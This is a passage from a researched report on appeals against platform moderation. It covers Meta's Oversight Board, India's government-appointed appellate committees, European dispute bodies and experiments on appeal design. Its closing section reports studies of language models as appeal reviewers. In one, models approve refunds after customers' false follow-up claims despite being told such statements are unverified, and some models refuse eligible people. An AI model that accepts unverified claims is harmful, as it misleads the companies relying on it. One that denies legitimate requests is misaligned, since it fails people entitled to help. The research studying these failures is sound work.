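The 29% rise can't have come from new accounts joining, because the team held the set of accounts constant. But another wave of protests, for example, could have caused it without any change at Meta, and if the protests were fading, 29% would understate the effect. The team also looked at Facebook, but the five-year review gives a rise only for Instagram. CrowdTangle also mainly covered public pages and groups, whereas most of the Board's cases come from ordinary users' accounts. A better measure would be the share of posts with the slogan that Meta removed before and after the change, which only Meta could calculate.

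The Board has a similar figure for "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta loosened its rule, the number of daily posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The count includes only posts with more than 50,000 views. It compares March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, so it has the same weakness.

### The pilot on disabled accounts

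The Board rules mainly on individual posts. In 2026 it began a pilot on disabled accounts, the problem that dominates individual users' disputes in Europe. Meta referred the first case, and the Board selected it in January. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, two of whose posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board upheld the account's permanent ban in June.

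The journalist got the account banned only because she knew people at Meta. After her first complaint to them, Meta removed a post that insulted her. After her second complaint, Meta found the bullseye posts and disabled the account. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

The Board also criticized how Meta treats the people it bans. Two of Meta's help pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day block on posting, one five strikes and the other ten. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a permanent ban was losing the ability to broadcast live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers have. Meta had imposed such restrictions on the account ten times without changing its owner's behavior. The Board suggested suspending a user's ability to post for a set period instead.

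More than 750 people and organisations submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Many were users who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content although they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These commenters chose to write in, and the Board could not check their accounts, so the comments show that the complaint is common but not how often Meta is wrong. The Board responded that an appeal is not effective if companies "run the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and human reviewers to take priority in borderline cases.

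In its submission on the case, SMEX (2026) asked for a right to appeal any action against a post or an account, which the Board can't grant. The Board's members say they have received innumerable complaints about lost accounts since 2020, but under its charter and bylaws it can't hear them as appeals.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations, so Meta did not have to respond publicly. The Board expects to make recommendations in later account cases. It announced the newest of these cases on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had disabled an Instagram account in February over a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. Apart from the picture, the account had posted nothing.

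Meta referred this case too, and the owner had not appealed the ban. In the June case the Board received no statement from the owner. Neither case involves a user who says Meta banned the wrong person, a complaint made in many of the public comments. The announcement came ten months after the ban, which would be a long wait for anyone whose income depended on the account.

When Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a US protest movement, became an issue in October 2026, the Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement rather than a ruling (Oversight Board, 2026).

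### Videos made with AI

The Board's rulings on AI-generated content concern people harmed by what others made with AI. In its first ruling on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement, in 2025, the Board asked Meta to give reviewers indicators, such as mismatched sound and picture, for spotting such fakes in bulk. Meta replied in August 2025, and again in June 2026, that it was assessing whether this was feasible.

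In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two AI-made videos from Facebook. One attributed invented views on immigration to a Scottish councillor. The other, part of a viral series, manipulated the likeness of a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board also made nine recommendations.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) bases the removal on hate speech against refugees, and the campaigner's case bases it on bullying. These grounds matter to anyone targeted by a deepfake, because a false video of the councillor saying something polite might have stayed online.

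Earlier in the year the Board had asked Meta for separate rules on AI-generated content, covering labels, records of where the content came from and when users must disclose that they used AI. Meta declined on 8 May 2026. It agreed to carry out three related recommendations in part, on detection tools, visible records of origin and watermarks for content from its own AI tools, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026). It was still studying two others, on penalties for undisclosed AI content and on more frequent warning labels.

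Meta adopted its current AI labels partly because the Board called for them after a case about an altered video of President Biden. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users viewed 360 million pieces of content with AI labels and Instagram users viewed 330 million. Users clicked to learn more on about 2% of the labelled pieces on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. These low figures do not show that the labels failed, since many users may have needed only the label itself. But a label does little for the campaigner, who complained that the video degraded her.

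### A few decisions and billions of users

Supporters of the Board can point to its effect on strikes. Its first policy opinion urged Meta to find milder responses to violations, and since early 2025 people who break a less serious rule for the first time have been able to avoid a strike by completing a short lesson. Over three months, nearly 3 million people started the lesson and at least 80% finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a strike. No panel could have heard that many cases, and even if the recommendation's true effect were a tenth of that, it would still reach far more people than the Board's rulings on individual posts.

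The argument is strongest where a mistake comes from a rule or a database, since correcting the source corrects every case. It is weaker where the right decision depends on the facts of each case. Even with a better rule on drugs, someone would still have to look at a seller's photographs to recognize that the powder in them is turmeric.

Critics say that almost nobody who appeals gets an answer, and that the Board can't stop Meta from changing course. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said in a news agency report carried by Dawn that moderation on Meta's platforms had become worse since the Board's creation, and that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster", with power to change how the platforms work. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, and the Board said three months later that the company had acted hastily. However,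 Meta later asked the Board what factors it should consider in deciding whether to exclude a country when extending Community Notes, the programme's user-written replacement, beyond the United States.

The Board concedes part of this in its five-year review. It admits to frustrations, says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and notes that no other platform has joined it or set up anything similar. It argues that it should continue because no other outside body can question Meta in this way and get answers, and because publishing a problem sometimes leads Meta to fix it after first refusing.

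The Board's most useful work for people whose cases it will never hear may be on Meta's internal appeals, where results are mixed. In 2023 Meta began letting people say why a removed hate speech post was acceptable, for instance because it was satire, and 80% of those who appealed in February 2024 used the option. The Board says Meta has since extended it to appeals under all its rules. Yet in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or attach evidence. Both accounts could be true if users could only choose from a list of preset reasons. The Board has also asked Meta to stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions. Meta said in January 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and it was still doing so in June.

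## Appointments, funding and incentives: the evidence on capture

Meta pays for the Oversight Board, the Indian government appoints the Grievance Appellate Committees, and in Europe complainants choose which body judges their complaint. Each arrangement gives someone influence over the reviewer, and capture can occur through that influence or through control of what the reviewer gets to see.

| Route | How it could work | Evidence that would show it |
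|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Reviewers try to please whoever can replace them | Members lose their posts after unwelcome rulings, or rulings soften as terms run out |
| Money | Reviewers favour the side that brings them income | Rulings shift after a change in fees or budget, or cases flow to the reviewers who side most with the payer or complainant |
| Choice of cases | Someone keeps awkward disputes away from the reviewer | A random sample of incoming disputes looks different from the ones reviewed |
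| Control of information | One side decides what the reviewer sees | The reviewer reaches a different result once it has the full file |

Power over a reviewer is a reason to suspect capture, but showing that capture has occurred requires evidence from the rulings, which the Indian committees don't publish.

### Officials as judges in India

*Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code 2021* (2024) reproduces the January 2023 notification that set up the three committees. Each chairperson holds the post because of their government job. According to Lokmat Times, the first three were the head of the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) and senior officials of the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The first committee's other two members were a retired police officer and a former chief information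 officer of Punjab National Bank. Whole-time members serve for three years "or until further orders, whichever is earlier", so the government can end a term at any time.

Bhandari had objected in The India Forum, before the government named anyone, that the rules set no minimum qualifications and describe no appointment process. She wanted safeguards such as independent finances or an all-party selection committee. After the appointments, two Internet Freedom Foundation staff members noted in The Wire's *The Next Step in Government-Led Internet Censorship Without Transparency Is Here* that the committees had no retired judges, practising lawyers, academics or people from civil society, and that members had "lucrative financial remuneration" but no security of tenure.

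The government replied to questions about the committees in parliament in April 2023. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Call on Social Media Takedowns* (2023) states that the government consulted the public, civil society and the industry before it added the committees to the rules. It also confirms that nobody can appeal against a committee's order, although a user can still ask a High Court or the Supreme Court to enforce constitutional rights. The consultation answers a complaint about how the government made the rule, but not the complaint about who picks the members. The government's better argument is its stated purpose of stopping large technology companies from infringing Indians' constitutional rights. If the companies are the main threat, the committees mostly need independence from them, and government appointment provides that.

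The first three-year terms ended in early 2026. Storyboard18's *MeitY invites applications for social media grievance appellate panels under IT rules* reported that the ministry wanted applications for new whole-time members by 27 December 2025. The ministry offered ₹175,000 a month plus ₹75,000 in place of a house and car. Six whole-time members at that rate cost ₹1.5 million a month, or about ₹4,300 per appeal at the 2025 caseload, excluding staff and the portal. Applicants had to write to the ministry's Cyber Law Division, which had told SFLC.in that it did not keep the committees' orders. If that is true, the office that recruits members has no file of their rulings to use in rewarding or punishing them.

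### The same ministries order removals

The appointments matter more because the Indian state is also one of the main sources of takedowns. For years it blocked content mostly under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. The Supreme Court upheld that section in 2015 because its grounds were narrow and it required reasoned orders and a chance for the speaker to be heard. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) describes how the government then built a second channel without those safeguards. In 2023 it authorised central and state agencies, including police officers, to send platforms notices about content that breaks any Indian law, and in 2024 it opened Sahyog, an online portal that delivers the notices. The February 2026 amendments cut the time to comply to three hours and required large platforms to automatically find and block exact copies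 of anything they had removed under such a notice.

Meta counts the items on Facebook and Instagram that it restricts in India under local law. The figures in the table come from Sinha, Zahra's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*, and Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*.

| Half-year | Items Meta restricted in India |
|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | 1,090 |
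| January–June 2023 | 9,470 |
| July–December 2023 | 4,460 |
| January–June 2025 | 28,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 41,357 |
| January–June 2026 | 5.44 million |

The last figure is 194 times the figure a year earlier. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026).

Meta attributes most of the increase to automated blocking of identical copies, and says orders did not rise in proportion. The government's count supports this. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities. Even if every address had been on Facebook or Instagram, Meta would have restricted about 18 items for each one. Google reported that government requests rose only 61%, to 4,006, in the first half of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content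 Under Scrutiny*.

But orders rose steeply through the newer channel. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, cites nearly 200,000 removal orders between March and July 2026, compared with 2,300 in a year ending in 2025. Meta has reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog so that software carries out the orders without any employee reading them.

Meta says it acted on requests from the two ministries, I4C and state police forces. Officials from the two ministries and I4C chair the appellate committees. Those three bodies accounted for a modest share of the restrictions before the rules changed. Meta's *India*, a page of its transparency report, attributes just over 9,000 of the restrictions in late 2025 to them, and more than 22,000 to court orders that local police submitted about AI-generated content on local politicians.

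The Indian government's Press Information Bureau says most takedowns in the past two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after this year's youth protests was political. Both may be right, since SFLC.in looked at one period and collects cases that come to public attention, while the government's claim covers all takedowns, including those of scams, which nobody disputes. On 25 November the social media head of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated blocking rule. The petition lists birthday greetings and wedding invitations that Meta blocked, all with the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the next hearing is on 18 January.

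The committees can't hear appeals against government orders, so their chairs don't review what their own agencies send out. But a conflict of interest could arise when a platform's software blocks posts as copies of material covered by an order. If Meta's software blocked a birthday greeting that was not a copy of anything unlawful, the mistake was Meta's, and the user could arguably appeal to Meta's grievance officer and then to a committee, whose chair might work for the agency that sent the original order. The user would probably not know which agency that was. Iyer reports that Meta's notices mentioned only a "legal request" or an automated system, without naming the authority or offering an appeal. X, however, told the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy that the electronics ministry had asked it to restrict his satirical post.

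The conflict of interest is plain, but whether it changes rulings is untested. The few cases that reached the courts point in both directions. The student wing of an opposition party waited more than 43 days for a decision on its Instagram account, which looks like bias. But a committee was also slow to decide the appeal against a video by Dhruv Rathee, even though the government's own lawyer wanted the video removed. A committee trying to please the government would have acted quickly. Comparing outcomes for political and non-political accounts would provide better evidence, and the ministry could publish that comparison from the portal without releasing any personal data. The ministry promised something close to this in the press release in TaxGuru's *Three Grievance Appellate Committees (GACs) Notified*, which lists "reporting and disclosures of GAC orders" as part of the process.

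India may extend the same design. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) objects to draft rules that would expand the role of the Inter-Departmental Committee, a separate panel of ministry officials that handles complaints about news publishers. The rules would let the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting refer content to the panel without a complaint from the public, and would cover news posts by ordinary users. Amnesty argues that this gives the executive control over speech with no independent check. Officials would be both complainant and judge, a dual role that the appellate committees so far do not have.

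### Certifiers and trustees

No European government appoints reviewers case by case, but national regulators decide which bodies may operate and can revoke the certificate of any that stops meeting the conditions. The first condition the European Commission lists is independence, including financial independence, from platforms and users. The list doesn't mention independence from governments. This omission matters little for a private non-profit in Dublin, but it matters more for Hungary's body, which is statutory, and for Austria's, RTR, which also runs the office of the regulator that certified it. The oldest certificates date from mid-2024 and expire by mid-2029, so no body has yet had to seek routine renewal from a regulator it may have displeased, and capture by certifiers remains untested.

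The trustees of the Oversight Board Trust formally appoint members of Meta's Oversight Board, but Meta chose the first co-chairs and selected the other early members with them. Members serve up to three terms of three years, and under the charter the trustees may not remove anyone because of a ruling. On paper, this protects them much better than an Indian committee member is protected. Meta's role in choosing the early members has not obviously led to friendlier decisions, since the Board called the company's January 2025 policy changes hasty and has pressed it all year over account bans.

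### Who pays in Europe

The Digital Services Act lets users choose which out-of-court dispute body hears their case and makes platforms pay its fees. These fees must be reasonable and may not exceed the body's costs, and reviewers' pay may not depend on who wins. When Appeals Centre Europe opened in 2024, it charged platforms €95 for each dispute and users €5, which it refunded to those who won. Users can now submit disputes for free.

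When users choose among dispute bodies that depend on case fees, the bodies could tilt towards users even if every reviewer is honest. If two bodies handle the same kinds of disputes, but one finds for the user 40% of the time and the other 60%, users who can compare them will file with the more generous one. Its income will grow and it will hire more reviewers like those it has, while the stricter body may have to close. The cap on fees weakens this incentive, because more cases should not mean more profit, but a body still needs cases to survive.

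Any pressure on dispute settlement bodies to please complainants would come mainly from organisations that file in bulk. They can compare bodies, which most individuals have probably never done. Three such organisations supplied over a third of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe examined in the year to March 2026.

Platforms also have some influence over dispute bodies. In an interview for *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025), Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, said he thought the biggest reason for differences in the number of disputes per platform was how clearly each one tells its users about the option. A platform can therefore cut a body's income by making that notice less visible. It can also draw out talks over sharing data. Hughes said in October 2025 that talks with YouTube had lasted almost a year without an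 agreement. In the same interview, Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said that a body that applies only the platform's own terms, without asking whether they respect fundamental rights, may defer too much to the platform.

The Centre also started with money that came indirectly from Meta, through a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, and Hughes had previously run the Board's administration. Its reviewers don't side with Meta more often than with its competitors, as we would expect if that history had made the Centre lenient. Their reversal rates for Facebook and Instagram fall on either side of TikTok's.

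### Tilt or real error

Critics of the European bodies can point to a reversal rate of 59% among the cases that Appeals Centre Europe examined in the year to March 2026, and 74% in the year to September 2026. The bodies can point to the same figures as proof of bad moderation. The rate cannot settle the matter. Let *s* be the share of examined disputes in which the platform really was wrong, and *t* the chance that the body finds for the user when the platform was right. If the body catches every real mistake, the reversal rate is

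*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*.

A reversal rate of 59% could come from a fair body if platforms were wrong in 59% of the disputes. It could also come from a body that sided with a quarter of the users who should have lost, if platforms were wrong in 45% of the disputes, or with half of those users, if platforms were wrong in only 18%.

Other figures are hard to reconcile with a very large *t*, though a tilt affecting one user in ten or one in five would be easy to miss. In Berlin, platforms reversed their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases before User Rights ruled. A company has no reason to favour the complainant, though it may sometimes give in because a reply costs more than restoring a post. TikTok also carried out most of the User Rights rulings against it, though it was free to ignore them. In Dublin, reviewers sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspensions they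 could examine. A body that only wanted more customers would have sided with the users, because suspended users are its largest group of complainants.

A regulator could test at little expense whether appeals bodies favour users. Several cover Instagram, so it could send the same hundred case files to two of them and to a panel not paid per case, then compare the decisions. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to suspect that the bodies favour users, but the data neither confirm nor rule it out.

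### What domain-name disputes suggest

A similar system for internet domain name disputes has a much longer record. Since 1999, trademark owners who believe someone registered their name in bad faith have been able to file a complaint with an approved arbitration provider of their choice, and they normally pay the fee. The provider appoints one panelist unless either side asks for three, in which case both sides help choose them. If the complainant wins, the domain name changes hands unless the holder goes to court.

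Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, examined more than 3,000 of these decisions in *Fair.com?* (2001). Complainants won about 82% of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, the two providers that received over 90% of the cases. They won 63% at a smaller provider, eResolution, which stopped taking cases later that year. Complainants won 83% of the time before a single panelist and 60% before three. At the National Arbitration Forum, six people decided more than half of the single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94% of the cases those six decided.

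These figures resemble those of the two imaginary bodies above, but selection could produce part of the pattern. Many domain holders never reply to the complaint, and they nearly always lose. Those who ask for three panelists have to pay half the fee, so they tend to have a defence. If half the single-panelist cases went unanswered and complainants won 95% of them, an overall rate of 83% would mean that complainants won 71% of the contested cases, and the gap with three-member panels would shrink from 23 points to 11. Selection is a less likely explanation for the six busy panelists' results, although the provider appoints the panelist after the deadline for a reply and could have given them the undefended cases. In a 2005 reassessment of the system, Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo argued that win rates alone could not establish bias and that complainants also cared about providers' efficiency.

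Even with thousands of published decisions, researchers showed that cases went to the providers where complainants won most, but did not settle why. The European bodies can't yet be compared in the same way with much confidence. Appeals Centre Europe received almost three times as many disputes as User Rights but had a lower reversal rate, 59% against 72%, the reverse of Geist's pattern. However, the two bodies handle different disputes and count differently. The Centre's own rate then rose by 15 points while its caseload nearly doubled. A market for generous reviewers would produce that result, but so would a wave of badly handled scam reports.

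There are reasons to expect less bias in Europe. Domain holders are often individuals facing a company's lawyers, whereas platforms are rich, permanent parties that can complain to the regulator about a biased body and can ignore its rulings.

### Meta's trust

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019, which it expected to cover two three-year terms, and announced another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decline to add more. No other company pays in and the Board earns nothing from cases, so its staff and members depend on Meta continuing to fund it. The Washington Post reported in April 2024 that the Board was preparing to lay off staff.

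Capture of the Board through its trust remains a suspicion. If the money influenced the Board, its rulings would soften as the fund ran down. The Board publishes every decision with its date, so a researcher could check for this, though a few dozen decisions a year would reveal only a large change. The Board's reprimands of Meta since 2024 are some evidence against such a change. Meta can limit the Board more simply by keeping subjects out of the Board's bylaws. Account suspensions, the largest source of individual complaints in Europe, were outside the Board's remit for its first five years.

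### Choosing the cases

The Board picks its own cases, and users file nearly all the appeals it chooses from. But Meta referred both of the account bans that the Board has taken up so far, and each concerned an account that few people would defend. The Board still used the first case to criticise how Meta treats banned users, but because of Meta's choice of cases, it has not yet tested the common complaint that Meta banned the wrong person. Publishing a random sample of the appeals that the Board turned down would show whether its selection is biased.

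In India, the committees are supposed to take every appeal within their remit, so they can screen out appeals only by deciding that they fall outside it. The Internet Freedom Foundation's staff cited press reports that a two-person unit would "evaluate and prioritise" appeals using unpublished criteria. SFLC.in's two failed appeals against Google ended at this stage, but both concerned one account, so they can't show a pattern. In Europe, users and campaign groups choose which cases to bring. This distorts the reversal rates, but platforms can control which cases are heard only by refusing to accept that a dispute is eligible.

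### Controlling the file

Control of information is the only route to capture where the evidence supports more than suspicion. In Prakash Kumar Singh's appeal, Meta kept its decision in place by sending the committee nothing, an outcome that the October ruling reported by Thapliyal has since ruled out. The case doesn't show that any committee member meant to help Meta, but a reviewer can serve a platform's interests unintentionally if its procedure lets the platform win by not responding.

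In Europe, a platform that does not respond loses the case, but Meta rarely carries out the resulting rulings, so not responding does it little harm. The outcome for a suspended user is much the same as it was in Delhi before October.

Meta also prepares the Oversight Board's case files. Nobody outside has compared a file with the full internal record, so the effect of Meta's preparation on rulings is untested. An auditor with access to both could make that comparison for a handful of cases a year.

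## Experiments and interviews on how appeals work

A platform's records cover only the appeals process it runs, so they can't show whether users would have felt worse treated without it, whether a longer form would have put off honest appellants, or whether a different reviewer would have caught more mistakes. Researchers study these questions by varying the process and comparing the results, mostly with paid participants online and occasionally with real appeals.

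### Does a right to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on automated moderation of social media posts, which compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of the forms made participants rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself. They also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, none of which a reviewer of a single post can fix.

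However, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that the scenarios were hypothetical and participants lost their appeals whatever they wrote. The experiment therefore measured what people think of an appeal they have lost, which may be quite different from what they think of having the right to appeal.

A later experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how the right to appeal affects perceived fairness. The 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose online loan request a bank's algorithm had refused. Each was randomly assigned to read that Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and add information, or could have a different human reviewer make a new decision. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem clearly fairer, with no detectable difference between them.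 Even so, participants did not think Kim had much say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at −1.8 without an appeal and −0.8 when Kim could add information.

Yurrita and colleagues also varied whether a bank employee oversaw the algorithm when its confidence was low. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness, and participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when a person was involved.

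Job seekers care much more about human involvement. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers set each system's features at random so that they could separate the effect of each feature on people's choices from the effects of the others.

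| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
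| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The results differ from Yurrita's partly because the humans had different roles. Kim's bank employee checked only the doubtful cases, whereas the hiring manager made the decision. The job seekers were also choosing for themselves, and they saw two systems side by side, which draws attention to any difference between them.

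Wang and colleagues found that an appeal added about as much to a system that wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as to one that wrongly rejected 10%. If applicants wanted an appeal mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Cutting the error rate by 20 points made people 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system, or about 1.4 for each point of error. By this rough calculation, the appeal matched an 11-point cut in the error rate, although at an error rate of 10% even a perfect appeal could remove only 10 points. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as exact. The survey also did not tell people how often a review succeeded, so some may have assumed that an error-prone employer would also review badly.

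Still, people seem to value the right to appeal partly for its own sake. That is a good reason to offer appeals, but it makes perceived fairness a poor test of whether they work, because a company could earn much of the approval with a process that corrects almost no mistakes.

Yurrita et al. (2025) interviewed 21 people and then ran an experiment with 223 on the use of algorithms in enforcing policies. They varied the human decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how capable and well-meaning participants thought the decision-maker was.

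### What a longer form filters out

One way to save reviewers' time is to ask more of people before anyone reads their appeal. Atreja and colleagues tested this on r/pics, a picture-sharing Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Volunteer moderators there can ban users, and Reddit requires them to allow appeals.

The experiment ran for four months in 2022. When a banned user appealed, a program randomly assigned them either to the usual process, in which the message went straight to the moderators, or to a bot that sent them a form first. The form asked what they had done and why, what they would do differently, and which rule they had broken. It also asked them to choose which of five comments the community should allow. The bot hid their messages from the moderators until they had completed the form. The median time to complete it was about five minutes.

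| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of those they saw | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the number of appeals moderators had to review by 70%, and they granted nearly as many as before. The reversal rate among reviewed appeals therefore nearly tripled, even though the original ban decisions were no worse. Only 9% of users whose first message a classifier flagged as toxic finished the form, compared with 33% of other users.

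Atreja and colleagues conclude that the users who gave up were insincere or toxic, but their data only partly support this. Of the 311 users who abandoned the form, 52 had sent a toxic first message. The other 259 may have been spam bots, people who didn't much care, or people who struggled to write in English. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell, because they collected no information about who the users were.

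The researchers estimated from each user's first message how likely the appeal was to succeed, and found that users with better odds were more likely to finish. But they trained the model behind those estimates on the outcomes of 6,543 earlier appeals, so it identifies people who write the kind of message that moderators tend to accept. Fluent writers may find that easier whether or not they deserve to return.

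There were also too few successful appeals to rule out that the form lowered the success rate. Allowing for chance, it could have raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points or lowered it by 5.5, half the 11% rate without the form.

Extra questions can sort appeals by merit only if people know what they are appealing against. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who finished the form said they did not know why the moderators had banned them. The final version told users to copy the reason from the ban notice, and the bot skipped anyone whose notice gave no reason.

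### Appeals as a second chance

In appeals, the moderators of r/pics mostly wanted to know whether the user understood the rule and would follow it in future, not whether the ban was wrongful. One told the researchers that a user's stated willingness to follow the guidelines was enough to lift a ban.

Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*, found the same approach on Discord, a chat platform where volunteers run separate communities. They interviewed 17 moderators and mapped the steps from the first review of an appeal to the user's return. The moderators had built structured procedures, with software to handle the volume, and used appeals to judge whether someone was ready to rejoin. Lee and colleagues contrast this with appeals on TikTok and YouTube, which mainly aim to correct errors. They argue that platforms could learn from the moderators' attention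 to context, though it takes up the volunteers' time and strains them emotionally.

The interviews are good evidence of what moderators try to do, but not of whether banned users felt heard, because Lee and colleagues spoke only to the people running the appeals.

This difference in purpose matters to anyone copying these systems. A form that asks what users would do differently suits people who broke a rule, but the spice seller in Pune did nothing wrong and needs someone to look at her photographs again.

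### Does a human reviewer correct the machine?

People who want to contest a decision usually ask for a human. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), social media users helped design better ways to contest decisions, and direct communication with human moderators was among the top three improvements. European law also requires staff to supervise platforms' answers to complaints. Whether a human improves the decision is a separate question that is hard to test.

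*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions that tests whether variation in an algorithm's assessments changes what human experts decide. It studies influence, not how many known machine errors reviewers correct, because admissions and similar fields often have no agreed right answer. Influence is a serious concern for appeals because a reviewer who leans on the machine's score will tend to confirm it. Virginia Tech has announced an admissions process that pairs human essay readers with an AI scoring system and flags cases where the two disagree. Such a comparison can only catch the machine's errors if the reader scores the essay without first seeing the machine's score.

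There is better evidence on what makes a second review useful, although it comes from a process in which a human also made the first decision. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026), two of whom work at Amazon, studied appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform. One reviewer screens each appeal, and a second, more expert reviewer re-examines the rejections. In 136 cases from early 2026, the second reviewers reinstated 48 sellers, or 35%.

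According to Du and colleagues, the second reviewers often succeeded by checking more rather than by reasoning better about the same file. They looked up suppliers, tested whether invoices were genuine and checked physical stock. Records of overturned cases contained, on average, 144% more of these checks than records of other cases. That figure may overstate the difference, since reviewers who overrule a colleague have a reason to write down everything they did. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a human who has only the information the software had, and no time to find out more, will correct few of its errors.

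### Language models as reviewers

Du and colleagues then built a system to predict what the second reviewer would decide. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the file and the first reviewer's reasons for rejecting the appeal. On its own, the model matched the experts' decisions in 70.8% of test cases. This rose to 87.5% when it had to tie each conclusion to a check that the evidence supported and could request more information instead of deciding. The full system, which also used records of how experts had resolved similar disputes, reached 95.8%.

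These percentages are less precise than they look. They match 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24, so the best result is only six cases better than the worst. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a request for more information as correct if the file lacked something essential.

The live results are more informative. The system agreed with the second reviewer in 132 of the 136 cases (97.1%, though Du and colleagues give 96.3% elsewhere). It never recommended reinstating a seller whom the expert kept blocked, but with 87 such sellers the true rate of that error could be as high as about 3%. Du and colleagues attribute the four disagreements to checks the system could not make. Their table implies that in three of them the system asked for more information about sellers whom the experts rejected. In the fourth, it rejected a seller whom the expert reinstated.

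A system that agrees with experts is not necessarily right, and agreement would be easier to achieve if the experts saw the system's answer first. A system that learns from earlier appeals can also repeat earlier reviewers' mistakes. In an experiment cited in *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from refusal to approval made a model more likely to approve an unchanged request.

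Yao and colleagues tested a weakness in AI models that matters especially on appeal, when a refused customer writes back. They prepared 130 requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, that clearly failed the written criteria because the company's verified records lacked one required item. They told the models that anything the customer wrote was unverified. After the refusal, the customer replied with a false claim that supplied the missing item.

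The models, from four developers, often accepted the new claim. In all seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, they approved replies containing the claim 14 to 49 percentage points more often than fresh requests containing it. One model approved 22% of the replies and 3% of the fresh requests. Asking politely for reconsideration or appealing to emotion, without a new claim, worked less than 2% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model tested, approved none of the requests, though its judgments had helped select the cases.

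Telling the models more firmly that everything the customer writes is unverified cut wrong approvals to about 5% or less for three of the four model families. But one of those models then approved fewer of the requests in which the company's records confirmed the missing item.

That trade-off hurts honest appellants. Outside the experiment, many people who write back with a new fact are telling the truth, and a model told to disregard whatever they say would not help them. Models also refuse some eligible people without that instruction. When Yao and colleagues added the missing item to the verified records, so that the request met every criterion, the models approved 86% to 100% of requests, depending on the model and setting. Asking for the document and checking it, as Du's system is designed to do, would protect both the company and honest customers better than a rule about whom to believe.

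### Refused loans and benefits

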